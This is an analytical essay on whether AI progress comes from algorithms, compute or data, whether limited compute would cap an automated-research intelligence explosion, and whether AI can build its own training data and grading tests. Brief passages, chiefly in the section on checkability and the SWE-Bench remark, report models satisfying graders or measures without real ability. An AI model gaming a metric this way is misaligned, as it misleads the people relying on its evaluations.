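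The correction is small because compute only triples between the two models. In the worked example at the start of this section, tripling compute multiplies the gain by 3^0.2, or about 1.25, while a 100,000-fold increase multiplies it by ten. The distortion is large when researchers compare present models with designs from a decade ago.

### Progress after pretraining

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han cover only pretraining. Since 2024, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought a one-time jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Ho's review cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from about 10 times the training compute. That estimate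 doesn't include the cost of running them, which is much higher than for other models.

Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, had undervalued data in his 2020 rule. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI's capabilities in recent years, and he supported this with figures that AI companies rarely publish. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, higher than o1, with almost the same pretraining loss.

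Models with equal loss after pretraining can still differ in total compute, because reinforcement learning uses compute too. Better evidence for his statement is that most Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than five times GPT-4's compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, five times the compute adds about 0.27 units of ability. Leading models improving at 0.55 units a year would have gained about 1.9 units between GPT-4's release and the autumn of 2026. Training compute explains only about a seventh of that gain for Claude models that kept up with the trend.

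OpenAI's models show the same pattern. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet Ho and colleagues rate GPT-5 higher by 0.56 units, about a year's progress at the usual pace, and extra training compute can't explain any of that difference.

These comparisons count only the compute used to train each model. A company may also have used compute to generate the training data with larger models, and it certainly used some on experiments to work out how to train the model. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

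### Where the findings conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "algorithmic":

| | Measure of progress | What counts as algorithmic | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Error in predicting web text | Architecture, training method, balance of model size and data | Experiments on data; reinforcement learning |
| Patel and Han | Ten easy tests | Model recipe only, with data counted separately | The change from LSTMs; large models; reinforcement learning |
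| Ho and colleagues | 38 tests of varied difficulty | Everything except training compute | Distilled models; scale-dependence; most compute used after pretraining |
| Kaplan | Capabilities after all training | Apparently everything except training compute | A division between methods and data |

Kaplan's statement and Patel and Han's result can therefore both be true. Suppose Anthropic buys 10,000 new programming problems, each with an automatic grader, and its next model improves. Patel and Han would count this as progress in data, while Kaplan, who compares algorithms with compute, would count it as progress in algorithms.

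The scale-dependent account still conflicts with events since 2024. If most efficiency gains come from running a few old inventions at ever larger scale, progress should slow when training runs stop growing. But Anthropic's models improved rapidly with runs that were modest by industry standards. Ho had already noticed in February 2026 that AI had advanced over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thought better data was a more likely explanation than scale-dependent innovations.

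Gundlach and colleagues' results end in 2023, so they may be a poor guide to the present even if they are correct for that period. Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, though nobody has measured how its compute-equivalent gain changes with compute. Forethought notes that small models plateau at much lower levels than large ones, and that reinforcement learning hardly worked until larger pretraining runs had made models more reliable. Recent progress may therefore have benefited from earlier growth in compute, and it could continue for a while without more.

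In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge accepts that new algorithms helped reinforcement learning to work, but argues that the breakthrough also came substantially from data, because it relied on those better pretrained models. He also saw signs in 2025 that architecture and training methods were starting to contribute more than they had in 2022 to 2024. His examples were DeepSeek's more efficient form of attention and Muon, a new rule for adjusting parameters that was beginning to replace AdamW.

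### The weak and strong forms of the claim

The weak form of the claim, that compute and data explain most of the gains in AI ability, is well supported for pretraining between 2019 and 2025. In the rough division above, compute and data account for about four fifths of the gains, and their share is even higher using Patel and Han's small-scale figures. At fivefold a year, training compute grows more than 15,000-fold in six years, compared with gains of 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from model recipes. On a logarithmic scale, the recipes contribute about a tenth of the total.

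This result depends on counting better data with compute. If the work of selecting and preparing that data were credited to ideas instead, the share from ideas would rise to about half on Ho and colleagues' central estimate. The evidence therefore supports a claim about new architectures much better than one about ideas in general. No change to the transformer since 2017 has produced a gain close to the one from adopting it.

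The weak form is doubtful for the years since 2024. Growth in training compute explains little of the progress in Claude models, so the claim holds only if data explains most of the rest. Data might explain that much if reinforcement learning improved mainly because of better problems and graders. No company has published a comparison of old and new training methods on the same problems, like the one Patel and Han did for pretraining.

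None of these studies directly tests the strong claim that no discovery could produce superintelligence without much more compute and data. Scale-dependence gives the claim some support, since the most valuable architecture of the period was worth far more to developers with large computers. But researchers can only measure inventions that have already been made. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the gains were highly concentrated, and suggest that future progress may again depend on a fundamentally new architecture.

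Kaplan's figures are evidence against a simple version of the strong form, because they show that AI can improve a great deal with little growth in the size of training runs. The figures don't cover how much compute Anthropic's researchers needed for the experiments behind those runs.

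## Whether more research effort can make up for limited compute

Forethought expects that soon after AI can do all of AI research, it could do as much thinking as millions of top researchers. These automated researchers would have to test their ideas on roughly the chips that companies already had. Progress could accelerate enormously if more thinking can make up for limited chips, for instance through better-chosen experiments. But if every good idea needs its own large experiment, most of the new researchers would spend their time waiting to run one.

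### A formula with two inputs

Much of the debate relies on a formula that economists use for workers and machines:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for research, and L is research labour by people or AI. Each is a multiple of its present value, so Y is 1 when K and L are both 1. The constant a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute, and ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other.

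When ρ is positive, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When ρ is negative, they are complements, so with fixed compute, extra labour helps less and less and can't raise the pace above a ceiling. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), which has diminishing returns but no ceiling. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ), instead of ρ. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

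Suppose a = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and compute stays at its present level. The formula is then

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × L^−0.2)^−5

As L grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 0.5^−5, which is 32. Even unlimited labour could make progress at most 32 times as fast. The table gives the pace for this and two other values of ρ:

| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the present | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
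| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) reports that estimates from the wider economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. With a = 0.5, that range puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier used a figure from US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and argued that a software explosion would then fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

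The ceiling depends heavily on a, the weight on compute, which Davidson keeps at 0.5 throughout because he considers it less important than ρ. The ceiling is a^(1/ρ), so it falls as a rises. If companies spend their money efficiently, a equals compute's share of research spending. Wu cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. If compute accounted for the rest, a would be two thirds, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would be 7.6 instead of 32.

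### Returns to research effort

Even if labour can replace compute, an explosion also requires r, the returns to research, to be above 1, because ideas get harder to find. When r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. Suppose each further doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes three papers, which two AIs write in a month and a half. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. Because the number of AIs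 doubles each time, progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last and slows down if it takes more.

In this example, r is about 1.7 in the explosion and 0.63 in the fizzle. Progress in a fizzle can still be fast at first. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings give about a 30-fold improvement in a little under a year.

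Estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1. Forethought collected central figures of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Its best guess was between 1 and 4, because those figures leave out many improvements in what AI can do. It halved that range to 0.5–2 for a fixed stock of chips, because growing compute may explain some of the past gains.

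Karthik Tadepalli's more recent estimate of r, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. He divides the logarithm of the rate at which AI is becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, about 2.5-fold a year, by the logarithm of the rate at which leading companies are adding staff, about 2.4-fold. His model leaves out compute for experiments, so the 49% of his simulations that end in an intelligence explosion don't account for that bottleneck.

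Most of these models treat a better AI as a larger number of identical AIs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says they therefore describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, and suggests treating their results as a rough lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming smarter. Tadepalli objects that if numbers can always make up for skill, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore models capability separately from efficiency, which is the tighter constraint in 80% of his simulations.

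### Combining the two conditions

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put both conditions into one equation:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is software efficiency, θ is a constant, and F is the formula above, which now measures effective research effort. φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find. λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. r is then λ / (1 − φ). Once AI can replace human researchers, L grows with A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Compute for experiments, K, stays fixed.

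What an explosion requires then depends on the elasticity:

| Compute and labour | Elasticity σ | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Borderline | Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's weight above 1 |
| Complements | Below 1 | φ above 1, so that ideas get easier to find |

In the borderline case between substitutes and complements, an explosion requires r to exceed 2 if labour's weight is a half, and 3 if it is a third. If labour and compute are complements, an explosion is much harder to get, because ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved (φ above 1). A fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. With complements and φ below 1, automation can still cause a temporary burst of rapid progress.

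### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, so if compute can replace researchers, companies should have started using much more compute per researcher. Halving the relative price of compute would raise compute per researcher sixfold if the elasticity were 2.58, and leave it unchanged if the elasticity were 0.

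In the first version of the model, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes them strong substitutes. The second version measures compute by how many experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs it can run, and the estimate was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

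The two versions differ because each computing operation became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. The largest training runs grew so fast that the price of an experiment of comparable size rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, wages shrank as a share of spending. When companies spend a larger share of their money on something, they are using it to replace other things if it is getting cheaper, but they probably can't do without it if it is getting more expensive. The same budgets therefore support either conclusion, depending on whether a researcher needs a certain number of operations or a certain number of large experiments.

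The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024, a ratio of one to three, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful. Wu cites another estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

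The first estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. Whitfill and Wu report qualitatively similar results however they vary the method, but calculating the prices another way lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 means compute and research effort are complements, but 0.89 is too close to 1 to be sure. With a = 0.5, it would put the ceiling at roughly 300 times the present pace. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check, but it relies more heavily on the assumed ratio. Wu's 2026 paper, co-written with Whitfill, calls the findings inconclusive.

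### Davidson's case against the bottleneck

Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply well to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changes by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could multiply labour by many thousands. A washing-machine factory also has no equivalent of testing an idea on a smaller model. These are good reasons to distrust the low ceilings, but they aren't evidence that the ceiling for AI research is higher.

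Economists also tend to find higher values of ρ over longer periods. One explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that firms eventually find ways of working that suit whatever they have in abundance. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. They would still have to find out which ways of working succeed with few chips, and that might take experiments.

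His point about skill is more persuasive. Estimates of ρ show what happens when a firm hires more workers, but automated researchers could also be smarter and faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. In the example with ρ = −0.2, a company would need a hundred times as many ordinary researchers to get the same speed-up. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and they concern differences within the range of human ability, not abilities beyond it.

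Better researchers could get more from each experiment by removing bugs before a run starts, choosing experiments that settle more questions, and stopping a run as soon as its result is clear. Davidson's imagined sceptic accepts this but replies that a company can improve its experiments only until they are as good as possible. After that, the sceptic argues, ideas keep getting harder to find, each one takes more experiments, and progress slows. How soon it slows depends on how wasteful research is now, which outsiders can't observe.

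AI researchers could also run smaller experiments and extrapolate. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI was predicting how one training recipe would behave at a larger size. Choosing between an established recipe and an unfamiliar one is harder, because the one that does better in a small test may do worse at full scale.

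Davidson's most important objection is that research depends on experiments rather than on compute itself, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. If software efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs to the formula double, so research effort doubles whatever the elasticity. An explosion then requires only that r is above 1.

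More efficient software doesn't make up for limited compute if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. It makes those models more capable too, and experiments have to keep up with them. The efficiency gain cancels out for this reason in Whitfill and Wu's second version.

Davidson replies that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. Progress should have slowed if it depended on those experiments, but it didn't. In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, calls this a fair point but thinks it overlooks how much larger a "small" experiment has become. A leading company's minor tests may now use dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have been a vast amount of compute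 a few years ago and may be enough to identify good methods without a full-sized run. Davidson's history is therefore good evidence that progress can continue while experiments shrink relative to the largest models, but not that it would continue if experiments stopped growing in absolute terms.

He also finds the low ceilings implausible. He can't believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and he doubts that the ceiling is below thirtyfold. He bases this on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

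Finally, AI can improve in several ways, and only one of them has to avoid the compute bottleneck. In 2025, Davidson cited better agent software and models that generate their own training data. Forethought added fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining, as a method that needs little compute. That example is weaker now, because companies have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which is part of this later training, though they rarely publish how much. Improving agent software still takes little compute, but nobody knows how much it can add to the abilities of a model that doesn't itself improve.

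### How much a small change in ρ matters

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He puts the chance of a software explosion at 10–40%, counting only a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year and without more hardware. He expects values of ρ in this range to make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But under the formula, a thousandfold increase in labour already makes progress 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and only 10 times as fast if it is −0.2.

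The difference is larger over a full year. Suppose that at today's research effort the next doubling of software efficiency would take six months, which is Forethought's estimate of the recent pace. Suppose also that unlimited automated researchers raise the pace to its ceiling, S, on the first day, and that efficiency gains don't allow more experiments. After a year, efficiency has multiplied by

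(1 + 2S × (2^(1/r) − 1))^r

| | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.2, ceiling of 32 | 65-fold | 760-fold |
| ρ = −0.1, ceiling of 1,024 | 2,000-fold | 720,000-fold |

Only the last of these meets Davidson's definition. If ρ is −0.2, r would have to be nearly 5 to meet it, which is above even Forethought's range for growing compute. Nobody can measure ρ precisely enough to tell −0.1 from −0.2, so the formula alone can't show whether an explosion would happen. Davidson's estimate therefore depends heavily on the claim that better software yields more useful experiments. A 65-fold gain in a year, which he wouldn't call an explosion, would still be far faster than the present fourfold.

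### Finding large-scale methods in small experiments

Experiments that use less compute help only if they can identify the methods that matter. Josephson and four colleagues looked for these methods in the published designs of language models since 2017, including the GPT, LLaMA and DeepSeek families. They called an advance compute-independent if it helps small models and keeps helping as they grow. A compute-dependent advance does little for a small model, or even harms it, and is useful only with a lot of compute.

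They then tested several advances on a reduced version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way of calculating attention on graphics chips), all compute-independent, together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. Josephson cites gains of 10 to 50 or more for compute-dependent advances. He estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far, and concludes that a software explosion would be harder than it might seem.

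Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs, is an advance whose value would not show up in a small test. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tried it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. Larger models run short of memory, and developers later used it in several of them.

The study is weaker evidence about how advances are discovered than about how much they are worth. Josephson's team tested only one size of model, so they relied on earlier research to decide which advances depend on compute. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances they found were the transformer and its derivatives, so the 99% figure mostly describes a single invention. And the transformer's advantage was visible without a large computer. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, as Forethought reports them, it was already about 6 times as efficient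 as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷ FLOP, which cost a few cents in 2025.

Researchers can therefore find a method like the transformer with little compute, even if it gives most of its benefit in huge training runs. This would help automated researchers working with a fixed stock of chips, because their company would already own a large cluster for the final run. They would have more trouble finding methods like multi-query attention, whose benefit appears only in models big enough to have the problem it solves. Josephson's team also left out reinforcement learning, where researchers often use smaller models but run many more experiments.

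### Why scale-dependence can support either side

Forethought compares scale-dependent innovations to a series of pools, each of which researchers can reach only with enough compute. This comparison can count against a software explosion. If past progress came from reaching new pools, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would be limited to the pools they had already reached. They may also have taken the easiest innovations from each pool when they first reached it, in which case returns would diminish faster than the historical record suggests.

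But the same comparison makes the historical record a weaker guide. The newest pools may be much richer than the old ones, and people have had little time to explore them. Forethought's paper suggests that if an explosion began when companies could afford runs of 10³² FLOP, it might produce many methods that are out of reach at 10²⁷. On this view, an explosion becomes more likely the longer companies keep adding chips before they automate research.

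An appendix to Wu's paper gives an extreme version of the pessimistic case:

C = min(A, T) × T

In a simple model, an AI's capability is the quality of its algorithms multiplied by its training compute, but the amount of compute limits how much better algorithms can help. If compute is 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Automated researchers could then make major discoveries that nobody had the compute to use.

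The appendix also gives a reason to doubt that real research works this way. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would use it well. They had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of small runs, although some academic researchers do so because they can only afford small runs. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for these methods. The brain's ability to learn from little data suggests that such methods exist, but academic research has not yet produced anything that rivals the largest models.

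### Experiments that could settle the question

More analysis of company budgets is unlikely to resolve this, because the budgets fit both of Whitfill and Wu's versions. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials instead. In the design Wu describes, an AI company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. This is expensive, so the paper suggests two cheaper alternatives. A company could use AI labour in place of human labour, or ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

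A company would learn very little about ρ by doubling its researchers. With a = 0.5 and fixed compute, twice the labour raises the pace by 40% if ρ is −0.2, by 41% if it is 0, and by 47% with Whitfill and Wu's elasticity of 2.58. No survey or trial could distinguish these increases. With a hundred times the labour, the pace rises 6-fold, 10-fold and about 35-fold in the same three cases, which are easy to tell apart. A company can't hire a hundred times as many people for an experiment, but it can run a hundred times as many AI agents, so the version with AI labour is better as well as cheaper.

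Its main drawback is that today's agents may be poor stand-ins for the researchers of an intelligence explosion. METR (2026) compared human and AI spending on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human labour cost very roughly $2,500 for each further 1% improvement. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars, according to Wu. That budget covered experiments as well as running the agents, so they probably stalled because they had run out of improvements they could find, rather than because they lacked compute. A trial with such agents could therefore understate how useful labour would be if the agents had better ideas.

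Other tests would directly measure how results change with scale. Wu's paper proposes that companies measure the gains from new algorithms at several sizes of training run, and Josephson wants someone to repeat his tests on larger models. A company could also restrict a team of agents to small runs, have them choose the most promising of many new methods, and then try their choices and a random sample of the rejected methods at full size. If the choices did much better, small experiments would be a good guide to full-size results, and fixed compute would be less of an obstacle. If some rejected methods did best, researchers would need large runs to find them. The small runs would cost little, but only a few companies could afford the full-sized ones.

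## Whether AI can supply the data and the tests it needs

Every experiment needs training data and a test of whether the model improved. AI companies can make some of the data and tests with the chips they already own. The rest depends on people and events outside the data centre, and collecting it could take longer than the research.

### What compute can make and what it can't

| Kind of data | Example | What limits the supply |
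|---|---|---|
| Human text | Web pages, books, published code | People have to write it |
| Filtered or synthetic text | A textbook chapter that a model has turned into exercises | Compute, and a way to tell good text from bad |
| Practice tasks with automatic grading | A program with a missing feature, and tests that show whether the model added it | Compute, and experts wherever a reliable grader is hard to write |
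| Experience of the world | Sales, laboratory results, hours of robot operation | Time, access and safety |

A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, so a company can have a model attempt a theorem many times and train the next model on the attempts that pass. A drug trial takes years to produce one result, and researchers can't return the patients to their original condition to try another dose. Transformer gives the extreme example of an AI that might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

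Patel argued in June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that a training task must be "grindable" as well as easy to check, meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop, yet AI learned to operate websites much more slowly than to program. Patel thinks one reason is that Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same purchase. Companies can build imitation websites instead, and AI will make that cheaper. But an election or a court case happens once, takes months or years, and doesn't show which decisions led to the result.

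Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. A company with a million easy programming tasks may need more of them, harder ones, or records of a different kind of work, such as how an analyst builds a financial model step by step. Compute helps most with quantity and least with coverage.

### The argument from missing practice

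Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, gives the fullest version of the data-bottleneck argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that superintelligence in every field would quickly follow. He thinks models become good at whatever they practise, and that AI companies have nothing for them to practise on in most kinds of work. Programming is an exception because the code on the internet is the work itself. For running a company or designing a drone, the internet has advice and commentary but no record of the steps. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

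He suggests imagining how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours creating the training material, and he believes most other kinds of work lack such material now. He argues that even a model that learned far more from each example wouldn't help if there were no relevant examples.

Zero is an exaggeration. A new employee also starts with general education and other people's advice, then learns the job by watching and trying for some months. If a model learned as efficiently as a person, it could do the same once a company gave it access. It would still need experience of the real workplace, as Reed says, but much less than today's models would.

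Reed's case against simulation is stronger. Automated researchers can't tell whether success in a simulated task means success in the real one. In software, for example, almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accepted on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real programs, would have failed review by the programs' maintainers. Reed also argues that some information doesn't exist until people act. No simulation can reveal what customers will pay for a new product if they haven't decided yet.

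Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in 2026 to sell training data, adds another problem with recording experts. A recording shows one way of doing a job that worked, but not whether other ways would have worked better or failed, which is information that grading requires. Ho expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on collecting data in the coming years, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. His business would benefit from that spending, but the companies' spending on outside data has already grown to billions of dollars a year.

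### Practice tasks built by AI

AI can now build many of its own practice tasks, and they are very cheap. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, used GPT-5 to create 1,000 imitation apps, such as shops, travel services and social networks. Each has a database, about 35 functions that an agent can call, and ten tasks with code to help grade them. A hundred apps cost about $57. The researchers trained small open models on 526 of the apps and then tested them on benchmarks that other groups had designed. The results for a model with 8 billion parameters were:

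| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, calling software functions correctly | 53.8 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3, simple tasks only | 53.6 | 80.3 |
| BFCLv3, hard tasks only | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| τ²-bench, conversations with airline, shop and telecom customers | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| MCP-Universe, real online services | 6.7 | 11.2 |

The practice helped the model use software it had never seen, which is evidence against the idea that models learn only the exact tasks they train on. But it hardly helped with hard tasks, and the model still failed almost nine times in ten on real services. It also did worse on BFCLv3's tests of hallucination, probably because the grading always encouraged it to call a function.

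Flaws in the apps didn't prevent these gains. Two AI judges found bugs in 74% and 83% of a sample of apps, respectively, and estimated that the bugs made 12–14% of the tasks impossible. The variety of apps mattered more than their flaws. A smaller model became much worse when trained on only ten apps, improved greatly with a hundred, and improved even more with 526.

Larger collections of environments also help, with diminishing returns. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a set of more than 45,000 automatically built programming environments. Scores on a version of SWE-Bench rose log-linearly with the number of environments, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. If that pattern held, ten thousand times as many environments would bring only four times the gain of a single tenfold increase. Automated engineers could build that many, but the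 environments would have to be much better or more varied to produce a leap in ability.

*GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports that computer-using agents improved steadily as the number of imitation apps used to train them rose from 240 to 969. The agents were also tested on imitation apps, so the results don't show that they improved on real ones.

Long tasks are hard to learn from even when a computer can grade them. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times and learns from the differences between its grades. If it succeeds with probability p and makes G attempts, the chance that every attempt gets the same pass-or-fail grade is

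p^G + (1 − p)^G

A model that succeeds 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts will therefore learn nothing from the task in about 85% of cases.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving partial credit. One AI, the proposer, explores an app, chooses a task and carries it out, saving the app's state at each stage. A second AI, the solver, then attempts the task and gets credit for each stage it reaches. The proposer's reward for difficulty is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, so the tasks get harder as the solver improves.

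On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, an agent trained this way completed 59.7% of the test tasks. An agent trained on human-written tasks, which took AppWorld's designers five months to produce, completed 62.7%. Explorer-Zero nearly matched the human-written tasks and checks, but its proposer explored apps that people had built.

Training on self-made tasks can also go badly wrong. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compared ways of grading the solver with ways of choosing which tasks to admit to training. A strict filter on the tasks kept training stable under every grading method tested, even one that rewarded the model for agreeing with itself. No grading method kept training stable without the filter. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead uses a small amount of human data to stop the tasks from drifting off course or becoming too alike. Neither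 remedy needs much human labour, but a filter works only if something can tell a sound task from a broken one, which is much easier in programming than in business strategy.

### What self-play in games shows

AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. It needed no human games because the rules decide who wins and a simulated board behaves exactly like a real one. Its opponent improved at the same pace, which kept the games at a useful level of difficulty. Self-play shows that AI can go far beyond the best human data when it has an exact simulator and a clear score.

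Few kinds of work provide either the data or the tests that AI needs. Lambert observes in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that the systems that surpassed people by the widest margin trained where a single domain was "the entire world". Self-play also suits programming, where running the code shows whether it works. Liu and colleagues point out that in a live app or a workplace, the AI that sets the tasks often can't tell at the start which goals are possible.

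AI can take much longer to learn when it has to practice in the physical world. Transformer cites the argument that developers of self-driving cars followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but needed decades instead of hours, because safety limited how quickly they could test each version. Developers can simulate roads, but Fortune's *AI models are choking on junk data* (2026) reports that this takes many hours of virtual re-enactment and that poor data makes models worse.

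Even some games are poorly suited to self-play. Reed spends weeks preparing strategies for Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game of war and alliances, but they fail within minutes because other people don't behave as he expected. An AI could play millions of games against copies of itself, but it would learn to deal with those copies, which might form alliances unlike those people make.

Forethought draws a more hopeful lesson from AlphaZero. AlphaZero's training method can learn either chess or Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. A method that automated researchers developed on digital tasks might likewise work on real-world ones. But chess and Go both have exact rules and a winner, so success in both is weak evidence about fields that have neither. As a better test, Forethought proposes developing a method on programming and mathematics and then seeing how quickly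 it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government IT systems.

### Whether AI research is checkable

Patel's 2030 forecast assumes that AI research resembles the checkable parts of mathematics. Cindy Wu, replying to his essay on X, objected that someone first has to define what counts as better. A measure is worse than useless if a model can satisfy it without gaining the intended ability, and Wu argued that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that are hard to game in this way. She thought Patel avoided this problem by saying that AI would automate data.

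Patel answered that good measures of general progress already exist:

- the error in predicting text that the model has not seen
- the time it takes to master an unfamiliar video game
- whether a model trained only on text up to 1700 can work out general relativity
- the number of open mathematical problems it solves

Prediction error is the best-established measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki calls it the main way OpenAI has tracked pretraining for years. On OpenAI's internal code, the error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. These numbers are logarithms, so a score of 0.99 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 corresponds to 2.1.

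The measure is precise, but Pachocki acknowledges that it corresponds to no task anyone cares about, depends on the choice of text, and misses the large gains from teaching models to reason step by step. A company could also lower its score by training on more code that resembles its own. No one knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so automated researchers could lower the score without knowing whether the model had improved at legal work, for example.

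Learning unfamiliar games is closer to the ability that Patel thinks models lack. But the test has to measure how quickly a model learns, since it could master almost any game with enough practice. In the debate that Patel hosted, Erdil forecast that AI would beat any game on Steam by the end of 2027 but that full automation would come only around 2040, which implies a large gap between mastering games and doing people's jobs.

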